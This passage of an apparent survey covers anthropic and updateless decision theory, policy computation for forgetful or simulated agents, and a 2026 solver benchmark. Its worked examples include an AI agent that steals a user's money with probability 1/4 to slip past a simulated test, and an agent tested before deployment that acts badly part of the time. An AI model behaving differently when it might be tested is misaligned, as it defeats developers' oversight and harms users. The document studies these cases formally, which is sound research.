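With these figures it is 1/1001, the same credence SSA gives when the reference class is all humans. Her real credence is still 1/2, and the post concludes that there is no extra risk. Another post, *doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, adds that the effect comes entirely from her preferences and would occur without any anthropic reasoning.

In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* (2018), an agent can consume resources now or in 20 years, with an even chance that a disaster will end humanity in between. If she cares only about her own consumption, she should wait if that would at least double its value. If she cares about average welfare and the populations are those above, waiting has to make the consumption worth at least 1,001 times as much. When a commenter on the 2017 post asked whether we must behave as if the risk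 were higher, Armstrong answered yes for consistent average utilitarians and no for those who care about the total. An agent designed to maximise average welfare would therefore neglect the long-term future even if its forecasts were accurate.

The 2018 post treats another of Bostrom's puzzles in the same way. A world government promises to create vast numbers of people if harmful but non-fatal gamma-ray bursts strike the earth. Under SSA, the promise seems to make the bursts less likely. Under ADT, the promise doesn't affect the bursts, but a government that cares about average welfare still has a reason to make it, because billions of untroubled new people would reduce the effect of the suffering on the average. The remaining problem is a familiar objection to averaging as an ethical theory.

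### Belief and action

Many philosophers think that ADT changes the subject. Seven journals, including *Mind* and *Synthese*, rejected Armstrong's paper. He recalls that some reviewers found it unimportant, while others were committed to a probability-based approach. One commenter on the 2018 post observed that the original Doomsday argument updates on a birth rank and doesn't involve anyone's preferences, so explaining why someone might bet on doom doesn't answer it. Another complained that ADT mixes anthropics with morality. A defender replied that ADT takes an agent's values as an input, as any decision theory does.

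*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to letting such results determine belief, because credences would then depend on whether the agent is altruistic, as they do in no other field. In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) defends the presumptuous philosopher's belief itself. Elsewhere in the series, Carlsmith argues that someone could ask for better odds because a copy is taking the same bet, yet be no less confident of seeing heads. Someone may also wonder whether the universe contains countless copies of her simply because she wants to know.

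Armstrong has moved some way towards this view. The 2017 paper calls probability the wrong tool for these problems, but in *Anthropic probabilities* (2019) Armstrong accepts that anthropic probabilities exist and says that different ones are correct for different questions. In *Anthropics* (2021), Armstrong suggests that an agent use SIA if it wants most of its copies to be correct, and SSA if it wants its copies to be correct in most universes. ADT is for the separate question of what to do.

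The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that ADT determines what we should believe about our location. It matters less to a designer who needs only good decisions and can specify the agent's values. If operators also want the agent to report how likely it is to be in a simulation, they will have to specify which of these questions they mean.

Researchers who study the long-term future have recently used ADT to rank possible worlds by how much our decisions matter in them. They combine a world's probability, the difference one decision makes there, and the number of agents whose decisions are linked to that decision. The ranking depends heavily on which agents they count and what they value. Some weight a world by the number of our exact copies, which favours worlds with many civilisations like ours. Others weight it by the resources that the copies' descendants could control. If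 they leave out our copies, our decisions matter most in worlds where no other civilisation competes with us for space, and matter less once each region that a spacefaring civilisation could reach contains more than about one such civilisation.

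## Computing a policy for agents that forget, are copied or are simulated

Once a designer has stated what the copies value, ADT's last step is to find the joint decision with the highest expected utility. This takes a line of algebra for a single coupon, but far more work when an agent has to prepare for hundreds of situations, some of which it may meet repeatedly without knowing it. Game theorists write such problems as decision trees.

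### Decision trees and their polynomials

Each path down the tree is one way events could go, and it ends in a payoff. At some points chance decides what happens next, with fixed probabilities, and at others the agent chooses an action. The choice points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and a policy gives each action the same probability at every point in the set. Information sets can represent forgetting, copying and simulation. For example, if a developer runs an agent in simulation before using it in the world, the agent's choice points in both runs belong to one information set. When a path passes through the same set more than once, game theorists call the agent absentminded, like the driver who cannot tell his exits apart.

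*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a small example. An AI agent that handles a user's money can invest it, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and hands over the money only if the agent invests there. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. If it steals with probability p whenever it has the choice, its expected payoff is

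(1 − p) × [3p + (1 − p)] = 1 + p − 2p²,

which is highest, at 9/8, when p is 1/4. Always investing is worth 1 and always stealing is worth 0, so the agent does best by choosing at random. A lone agent that remembers everything never needs to do this.

In general, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. The probability of reaching a given end of the tree is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead there, and the expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs at all the ends, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The probabilities at the chance points are fixed numbers, so the only variables are the agent's action probabilities. If a path passes through an information set twice, the same variable appears twice in the product, which is how p² arises in the example.

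One can also turn any polynomial into a decision problem. For example, each variable in 2x²y − 3xyz can be the probability that the agent goes left at one information set. A fair coin selects one of the two terms. If it selects the first, the agent gets 4 for going left twice at the set for x and once at the set for y. If it selects the second, the agent loses 6 for going left once at each of the three sets. Otherwise, the payoff is 0. Since each term is selected half the time, the expected payoff is the original polynomial.

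An example that Tewolde and colleagues used in 2026 has three choices in a row, all in one information set. The agent gets nothing if it leaves at the first or second choice, 10 if it leaves at the third, and 1 if it never leaves. If it continues with probability c each time, its expected payoff is

10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³.

The slope of this curve is 20c − 27c², which is zero at c = 20/27 and at c = 0. The best policy is c = 20/27, worth about 1.83, while always continuing is worth only 1. The policy c = 0 is worth nothing, but it also passes the usual first-order test for a maximum, which rules out a policy only if a small change to it would raise the payoff in proportion to the size of the change.

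### Why the best policy is hard to find

With one variable, a computer can compare the points where the slope is zero. This becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because finding the best policy is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows of such a method.

In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding a forgetful agent's best policy is NP-hard even if the agent has a single information set and the tree is only three steps deep. It is also NP-hard in trees four steps deep where the agent is never absentminded and has just two actions at each information set. Finding a nearly best policy is hard too, because it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a given target or every policy misses it by a fixed margin. But if a lone agent remembers everything,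 a computer can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

These results concern the worst cases, so a method could still work well on the problems designers meet. But looking for an EDT equilibrium instead of the best policy is not a general shortcut. If an agent that uses EDT with double halving has only one information set, it compares every possible policy, so only the best one is an equilibrium. Finding an EDT equilibrium is therefore NP-hard too.

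### What makes a CDT equilibrium easier

In a CDT equilibrium, an agent with a thirder's credences never expects to gain by changing a single act. In the example with three choices, an agent that follows the best policy, with c = 20/27, always reaches the first choice, reaches the second with probability 0.74 and reaches the third with probability 0.55. Continuing instead of leaving gains 2.47 at the first choice and 3.33 at the second, but loses 9 at the third. Multiplying each amount by the probability of reaching that choice gives two gains of 2.47 and a loss of 4.94, which cancel, so the agent has no reason to deviate.

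This weighted sum is also the slope of the payoff curve at c = 20/27. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the CDT equilibria are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, the policies at which no small shift of probability from one action to another raises the payoff to first order. The policy c = 0 is a KKT point because an agent that expects to leave at every other choice gains nothing by continuing once.

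A computer can look for a KKT point by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving uphill, calculating the slopes by going through the tree once in each direction. The time it needs to satisfy the KKT conditions to within ε grows only as a power of 1/ε. But if the designer wants the error to shrink exponentially, the problem is complete for the class continuous local search, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

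Moving uphill will not usually end at c = 0, because even a tiny chance of continuing has a positive expected payoff. Other poor equilibria are harder to escape. The simplest simulation problem that Tewolde and colleagues describe has an agent that gets 10 for a bad act in the world and 1 for a good one. Before putting it to use, the developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second test with the same probability. A bad act in a test ends everything with a payoff of 0. If the agent acts well with probability g, its expected payoff is

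(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best g is about 0.55, worth 2.43. Always acting badly (g = 0) is worth 2, but raising g slightly from there lowers the value, so a program that starts very close to g = 0 will stay there. Testing changes this agent's own best policy from always acting badly to acting well more than half the time.

### The 2026 benchmark

To find out how such methods perform in practice, Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark of 61 decision problems, whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million points. The problems belong to three families:

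- In the simulation problems, a developer may test the agent several times, and in several kinds of situation, before using it for one or more rounds.
- The privacy problems ask the agent to find suitable candidates, such as blood donors, in a network where they are clustered together. The agent remembers the suitable people it has found and forgets everyone else it checked. On a grid, this resembles a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed.
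- The random problems have randomly generated trees, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

The paper compares eight methods. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best policy and proves that it is the best before stopping. The other seven look only for a CDT equilibrium. Three of them are forms of gradient descent, which moves the probabilities in the direction of the slope by an amount the user has to tune. One of these three, AMSGrad, adjusts its steps according to past slopes.

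The remaining four need no tuning and use regret matching, a technique from programs that play poker. For each action, the program keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the policy it was using. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. Regret matching+ differs only in resetting negative totals to zero after each round. The other two are predictive versions of these methods, which estimate the next slope from the last one.

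Each method had four hours per problem, or twelve hours for three of the largest. The researchers ran the seven equilibrium methods from twelve random starting points and reported the median.

| Method | Problems where it reached the required precision | Problems where it got the best payoff of the eight | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% | 8.0 |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% | 5.1 |
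| Optimistic gradient descent | 72% | 44% | 5.8 |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% | 3.4 |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% | 2.7 |
| Predictive regret matching | 79% | 74% | 4.2 |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 80% | 70% | 4.0 |

Gurobi finished only on the smaller problems. On a simulation problem with 13,000 points, Gurobi took more than four minutes, while regret matching reached the same payoff in one second. On the largest simulation problem, with 4 million points, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching+ took 7 minutes to reach the same payoff.

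Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude in speed. This is fair for plain gradient descent, but AMSGrad reached the required precision more often than any form of regret matching. The comparison favored AMSGrad somewhat, because the researchers tried 27 settings of it on each problem and reported the best. AMSGrad also sometimes stopped early at a worse policy. For example, on a privacy problem with 2.2 million points, it finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while regret matching+ took more than three hours and got 16.36.

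When Gurobi did finish, the other methods had usually found the best policy as well. The exceptions are among the random problems. On one with 12,200 points, Gurobi took almost two hours to prove that the best payoff is 1.00, while the other methods had stopped at lower values within seconds. The paper also constructs problems on which the other methods fail badly. If the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², the best policy is x = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the payoff and its slope are both 0, so it stays there. Gradient descent finds the best policy if it starts close enough to it.

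The benchmark gave no theoretical reason to expect regret matching to work on these problems, but *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) supplies one for regret matching+. It proves that regret matching+ gets within ε of a KKT point after a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε⁴, given suitable starting totals, or as 1/ε⁸ if all the totals start at zero and there are several information sets. Plain regret matching can take exponentially many rounds even when two players with identical payoffs each make one choice, a problem equivalent to one agent with two information sets. This is because an action that does badly early on can build up a large negative total and then go unplayed long after it has become the right choice. The two methods did about equally well on the benchmark, so this result is a good reason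 to prefer regret matching+.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulated chooser

Newcomb's problem is a small tree of the same kind if the predictor works by simulating the agent. There is one information set, which the agent visits once in the simulation and once in the world. If it takes only the closed box with probability p, its expected winnings in dollars are

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

since the simulated choice fills the closed box and the real choice determines whether the agent also takes the open one. The best policy is to take one box every time.

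Whether an instance will follow this policy depends on what it wants. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a person who thinks she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation. If she wants the real participant to be rich whichever of the two she is, CDT favours taking one box by $499,500, the same figure Cooper and colleagues reach.

Now suppose that a simulated participant would not care about the real one. Her choice then matters to her only if she is real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is therefore −½ × $1,000 = −$500, and CDT recommends taking both. If the predictor is accurate, EDT recommends one box whether or not a simulated participant would care about the real one. If she would, EDT values taking one box at $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the two instances choose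 alike. With R close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure for the same case, because EDT takes into account both instances' choices and CDT only one.

Neal doubts that a simulated participant would be indifferent to the real one. The simulated participant's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's, and she is never sure that she is not the real one. Someone who cared only about whoever she is at this moment would also have no reason to care about her own future. This argument is persuasive for people, but a program may have whatever goal its designer gave it. If the goal refers to the money that this instance receives, the program may take both boxes even though every instance reasons correctly.

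The argument also depends on how the predictor works. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, so a participant cannot rule out being a simulation. If the prediction instead comes from statistics about similar people, he argues that the participant should take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, conscious or not, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation. Neal leaves AI participants aside because they raise further puzzles, such as whether two identical runs of a program are one conscious being or two. He notes, however, that a predictor could copy a program's state and run it on a faster computer, which would make the prediction perfect.

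A human simulation would be imperfect, so the predictor might run three and go with the majority. If each instance takes one box with probability p, the expected winnings are

1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it beats always taking one box by 8 cents, so randomising can help slightly here as well. An instance that follows CDT has no reason to abandon the policy. It has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000, and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, in which case its vote matters only if the other two disagree. At this p, the expected loss and the expected gain from taking one box are exactly equal.

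Neal does not discuss a second CDT equilibrium, in which every instance always takes both boxes. If an instance expects all the others to take both boxes, its own vote can't change the majority, and taking one box just risks losing $1,000. This equilibrium is worth $1,000 instead of about $1 million. It doesn't exist with a single simulation, because the one simulated vote always decides.

### When one step produces several successors

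So far the designer has known the whole tree. An agent that has to learn how its world works faces a further difficulty if the world can copy it. The usual model for such learning is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and its current state. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an anthropic version in which one step can produce several successors, each in its own state. The aim is a high payoff for an agent drawn at random from the population at some late time.

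Consider robots that have two states, A and B, and no choices to make. At each step, a robot in state A moves to B, and a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B. If we start with one robot in A, after two steps there is one robot that remembers ABA and one that remembers ABB. After three steps there are three robots, with the memories ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. The fraction of robots whose memories start with ABB is 1/2 after two steps, 2/3 after three, 3/5 after four and 5/8 after five.

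A Bayesian learner considers hypotheses that each give a fixed probability to every sequence of observations. No such hypothesis can match the average robot's memories at both the second and third steps, because it would have to give ABB a probability of both 1/2 and 2/3. The two probabilities differ because copying a robot later changes how many robots remember its past.

In this example the fractions converge to about 0.618, so a single hypothesis can describe the long run. This is not possible in general once the robots can choose their actions. Suppose that one action tosses a fair coin to put the robot in state A or B, a second duplicates any robot in A, and a third duplicates any robot in B. If the robots alternate between tossing and duplicating those in A, the average robot will remember that two thirds of its tosses led to A, compared with one third if they duplicate those in B instead.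 The coin's apparent bias therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss. A hypothesis about the environment is supposed to give the chances of an observation without reference to later actions, so no single hypothesis can be right for both policies.

Kosoy's solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions and picks the policy with the best worst case. An imaginary adversary chooses a time and guesses the robots' policy up to then. The adversary simulates the population that this policy would produce, draws one robot from it at random, and makes the agent live through that robot's history. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, it receives the highest possible reward. An adversary who wants the agent to do badly will therefore guess correctly, so the agent judges each policy by what the average robot would experience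 under it.

Kosoy expects a learner of this kind to approach the best possible average payoff, but has not proved it. If the method works, it should work for any fixed way of weighting the robots in the average. The theory of learning would then not depend on how copies are counted, though the designer would still have to choose which average the agent maximises.

### Agents that include themselves in their model

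In another line of work, the agent predicts its own actions. This work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones, but it keeps its own policy separate from the environments it is learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an embedded agent, whose hypotheses are universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings. This agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations.

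This makes a difference when the surroundings contain a copy of the agent. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The agent gives a weight of k to universes where the other player runs the same program and chooses identically. The remaining weight goes to universes where the other player tosses a coin. At first it thinks itself equally likely to cooperate or defect in either kind of universe. If it cooperates, it rules out the universes where both copies defect, and its expected payoff is

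3k + 1.5(1 − k).

If it defects, the figure is

2k + 3.5(1 − k).

It therefore cooperates whenever k is above 2/3. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its surroundings assigns a fixed probability to the other player cooperating, so it expects to gain 2 by defecting, whatever that probability is.

Meulemans and colleagues call this coupling of beliefs a principled response to functional similarities between agents. Two AI systems can be similar because they come from the same base model or because they have learned similar solutions to the same task. The coupling doesn't need a special assumption about copies, because an agent that favours simple universes starts out expecting some similarity. A universe in which two players run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run two unrelated programs.

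The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its hypotheses include the real universe. This is hard because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Adding the real universe to them can change what the agent does, and then the added hypothesis no longer describes the real universe. The paper proves that there is an idealised predictor that avoids this regress and can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Embedded agents whose hypotheses include the real universe eventually settle on policies that are each approximately the best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

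The theory handles copying better than forgetting, because its agents choose based on their complete history. It also brings back a problem with EDT, which is that an embedded agent can treat its choice as evidence about agents that are merely similar to it or in similar situations. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, such inference led Beauty to accept bets that lost her money however the coins fell.

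## Weighing worlds that may turn out to be logically impossible

The calculations so far have assumed that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real program has limited computing time, so it may know the exact definition of a number without knowing its digits. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the digit of pi at position 10^100. The definition of pi determines whether this digit is odd or even, but an agent that cannot calculate it can do no better than assign each a probability of 1/2. This is logical uncertainty, which Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs.

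The standard rules of probability give a probability of 1 to everything that follows from a certainty, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should also be certain of every digit of pi. Logical induction drops this requirement. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, the agent sets a price each day for every arithmetical sentence, as if the sentence were a stock, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The price of "this digit of pi is odd" can stay near 50 cents on the dollar until the digit is proved odd or even.

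Until then, the agent gives weight to both an even case and an odd case, although one of them contains a contradiction. If it has only bet on the digit, it can drop the contradictory case once it has the proof. It is less clear what the agent should do if it would earlier have wanted a deal that accepts a loss in one case for a gain in the other.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a deal is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Judged ex ante, a policy of paying is worth

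½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

An agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay once it knows that the coin landed tails, because paying would just lose $100. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy that was best under its prior weights.

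If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, CDT can also support paying, for the same reason it can support taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

In a variant of the problem, the 10,000th decimal digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the even case. For an agent that has not computed the digit and has no reason to think Omega chose it unfairly, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. The digit is 8. Should an agent that has worked this out still pay?

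*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by considering what program the agent would write. Suppose an AI that is too slow to compute the digit writes a faster program to face Omega on its behalf. The AI only has to decide whether the program will pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits will accept, so it will write a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

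The objection to paying is that the agent does it for the sake of a world that could not have existed. A commenter on the same post argues that UDT starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and that observations, such as seeing the coin land tails, only locate the agent within that collection. The commenter contrasts this with a proof that the digit is even, which shows that the odd worlds never belonged in the collection, so the agent should reevaluate its whole policy. Paying doesn't help in any of the remaining worlds, so the commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should refuse.

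The argument for paying is strong for a designer who does not know the digit, because the designer expects a program that pays to do better than one that refuses. It is weaker for an agent that already knows the digit and has made no commitment, because that agent needs a further reason to follow the plan of a predecessor who knew less.

Some deals require no concern for impossible worlds. Suppose Omega asks for $100 regardless of whether the digit is odd or even, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid in the opposite case. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases in which every branch gains "all-upside", and suggests that agents could handle them with good general guarantees. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, where one branch loses so that another can gain. According to the post, such cases will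 probably require compromise.

### What the agent would have done

The digit version also raises a problem for Omega. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers this question undefined, because a correct check would have shown that the digit was odd. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so one can prove that if the digit is even, the agent both pays and refuses.

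Omega could instead find the step in the agent's program that computes whether the digit is even, replace the result with "even" and run the rest. This is easy if the program uses the fact in only one place, but a fact such as "1 is odd" affects almost everything a program does. The answer may also depend on how Omega makes the edit. An agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted.

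Another suggestion in the comments is to compare proof lengths. If the shortest proof from "the digit is even" to "the agent pays" is much shorter than the shortest one to "the agent refuses", Omega should predict that the agent pays. The intuition is that the short proof follows the agent's reasoning, while the long one has to compute the digit and use the contradiction. But a reply points out that some digits might have very short proofs, and it is unclear why an agent should lose money because of that.

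*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which describes discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, turns the idea into a decision procedure. The agent gives weights to several theories, some of which may be inconsistent. Each might consist of ordinary arithmetic plus an assumption such as "the billionth digit of pi is even". To evaluate a program that it could run, the agent samples random proofs from the theories, with probabilities that depend on each proof's length, and discards the invalid ones. The probability it assigns to a particular payoff is the fraction of valid proofs about running that program that end in that payoff.

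The agent chooses a program to run rather than an answer to give, because a program can compute the digit when that is useful. In an ordinary bet on whether the digit is odd or even, a fixed guess is right in only one of the two cases, which carries half the weight, while a program that computes the digit first is right in both. In counterfactual mugging, a program that pays when asked is still worth $4,950. An agent using this procedure therefore pays Omega without losing the ability to do arithmetic, but its designer must supply suitable weights for the theories.

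There is still no accepted general theory of reasoning from logically impossible premises. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that agents embedded in their environments need one, and discuss two approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search. Meulemans and colleagues say that logical counterfactuals are not yet mathematically well defined, and their embedded agents don't use them.

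### Caring about both cases

Some writers prefer to say that the agent cares about both cases. One test is whether you would pay a penny now, unconditionally, to save your family from dying if some distant digit of pi is even. You would presumably pay it, and you would presumably also pay a penny to save them if the digit is odd, although you know one of the two cases is impossible.

It would be false to say that both cases exist, and ordinary probability gives the impossible one a weight of zero. Describing the weights as degrees of care avoids both problems. It also makes it easier to see how someone could keep giving weight to a case after it is proved impossible, since learning a fact does not automatically change what they value, but it does not show that they should. Most people would presumably stop paying for the impossible case once they had computed the digit.

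*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a programmer might have to give an AI a fixed set of "logical degrees of caring" about mathematical statements. A commenter objects that the agent should care about whatever the statements describe, rather than the statements themselves, which are part of its description of reality.

### Minds that nobody runs

A program has a definite output even for inputs it will never receive. Benya Fallenstein uses the term "l-zombie", short for "logical philosophical zombie", for a mind that would exist if somebody ran a certain program, but nobody ever does. By definition, an l-zombie has no conscious experiences, yet its program determines that it would say "I have conscious experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie."

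Fallenstein thinks l-zombies probably do not exist, because the universe seems large enough to contain every physically possible human brain. But if the universe is much smaller, almost all mathematically possible minds never run. An agent that refused to treat its own experience as evidence would then have to conclude that it was almost certainly an l-zombie.

Fallenstein's solution is to evaluate the inference "I think, therefore I exist" as a policy. If every mind makes this inference, all the real minds are correct, and nobody experiences the l-zombies' mistake. This is a good policy as long as the l-zombies' conclusions have no effect on the real world.

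A predictor can make your choice in one world affect what happens in another. In Fallenstein's example, Omega tosses a coin that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It then tells you that the coin landed heads and lets you choose whether it creates a friendly AI or destroys humanity. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI only if it predicted that you would choose destruction after heads. Otherwise it would have destroyed humanity. Humanity therefore has a 999 in 1,000 chance of survival if your policy is to choose destruction after heads, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if your policy is to choose the AI.

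Fallenstein concludes that you should choose destruction. If you argued that you are conscious and therefore real, you would infer that the coin landed heads and choose the AI. But if the coin had landed tails, the l-zombie whose answer Omega predicts would have reasoned in the same way, and humanity would have died. You should also be sad about choosing destruction, since anyone who actually experiences making this choice is in the world that Omega is about to destroy.

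Some commenters doubt that Omega could predict a person's answer without running that person's mind. Fallenstein replies that Omega could use other evidence, such as what the person has written about similar problems. This seems right when the person has already discussed the choice in public. But if Omega had to follow the person's reasoning step by step, it would be hard to explain why that did not count as running the mind.

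### Where to stop updating

Fallenstein also imagines that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so you would never have wanted to commit to choosing destruction. In 2010 Fallenstein thought that the only reason to make such a choice was that you would have wanted to commit to it earlier, but later came to favour destruction even here. On this view, the agent's starting point can be a state of ignorance that it was never in.

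Demski (2026) argues in *Coherent Care* that UDT can find the best policy for a given problem only if somebody supplies a prior, and that it is an open philosophical question which mathematical truths the prior should include. If the prior includes the 10,000th digit of pi, the agent refuses to pay Omega, but if it leaves out simple arithmetic, the agent may make sacrifices for worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5.

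An early starting point can be costly. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a case in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Omega would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. The calculation is the same each time, so UDT pays forever. Many people would start to have doubts after a hundred weeks, especially if Omega were using a digit of pi instead of a coin.

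The post's other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents that update in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal weight to Earth and Lizard World, and the lizards will reward it only if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an agent using UDT will refuse on Earth, however long it has lived there. If Lizard World has a weight of only 1 in 1,000, a reward of about $5 million has the same effect. A prior broad enough to learn from will contain many strange worlds like this.

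In the comments, Dai replies that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem, since they may expect a god to reward them after death for not eating apples. Dai thinks a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight. But an updateless agent, unlike an ordinary one, can't stop worrying about lizards once it has good evidence that it lives on Earth.

Martín Soto objects that no general rule can identify in advance which facts are safe to learn. For any fact, an agent must either update on it and lose some possible deals, or ignore it and lose the benefit of knowing it. Demski accepts this for one decision, but thinks an agent facing a long series of decisions could pay Omega some of the time and limit its losses in every branch.

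### Open-minded updatelessness

Open-minded versions of UDT let the agent revise its prior without updating on everything it observes. The idea dates from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which considers agents that think of a possibility they had overlooked. Such an agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of this possibility, and adopts the policy that is best by that prior.

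Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice loses 10 if they crash and 1 if only she swerves. Her opponent can predict her policy, so she plans never to swerve and expects him to give way. When he keeps going anyway, she realises for the first time that he might be a reckless type who never swerves. If her revised prior probability of this is p, the policy of never swerving is worth −10p and the policy of swerving when he keeps going is worth −1. She should swerve if p is above 1/10.

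But a normal opponent who foresees this can keep going just to make Alice think of the reckless type. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy, and leave aside how such an agent should handle logical uncertainty.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated on its first f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit. The agent can still make deals across recent uncertainties, but it eventually accepts every fact and stops paying Omega for the same coin toss. The post leaves open whether some broad prior would let standard UDT learn in this way, and it does not present Eventual Learning as a firm requirement of rationality.

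In a December 2025 comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy proposed that an agent should stay updateless about physical facts but learn logical ones. Such an agent would pay Omega in the coin case and eventually refuse in the digit case. Kosoy has a formal learning criterion that expresses this idea and expects it to imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not proved that it does.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) treats the agent's choice of policy as a bargain among its hypotheses. In the main example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If only the actual world counts, the AI's best policy is to find out which humans want and make that, which has an expected value of 95. But if humans care just as much about what the AI would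 have made in the other world, that policy is still worth 95, while always making rainbows is worth ½ × 200 = 100. UDT then makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

Geometric UDT starts from what each hypothesis would get if the AI updated in the ordinary way, which here is 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. Among policies that improve on both figures, it picks the one with the greatest product of the two gains. Here neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the puppy hypothesis keeps its 90. A commenter objects that humans with such values should prefer rainbows everywhere, because rainbows are worth more on average. Demski answers that the AI should protect whichever values are the true ones, even if this lowers the average.

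Bargaining breaks down if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Any policy that does better under one does worse under the other, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero, even when a different policy would do better under all the other hypotheses. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs.

*Coherent Care* suggests using the same method to decide how updateless an agent should be. If the agent treats heads and tails as separate parties to the bargain, it refuses to pay Omega, because the tails party would lose $100 and gain nothing. If it treats them as a single party, it follows standard UDT and pays. The designer's choice of a starting point then becomes a choice about which possibilities to treat as separate parties. Demski says this picture is not fully worked out.

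The most developed formal results concern whether an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results on when agents using several versions of UDT keep their properties over time, which they call "tiling". According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that an agent using Dai's first version of UDT has no strict preference for changing itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent would already know every digit of pi, so the theorem does not cover the digit version of counterfactual mugging. The later work tries to replace omniscience with a weaker condition on a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to sentences it has not yet proved.

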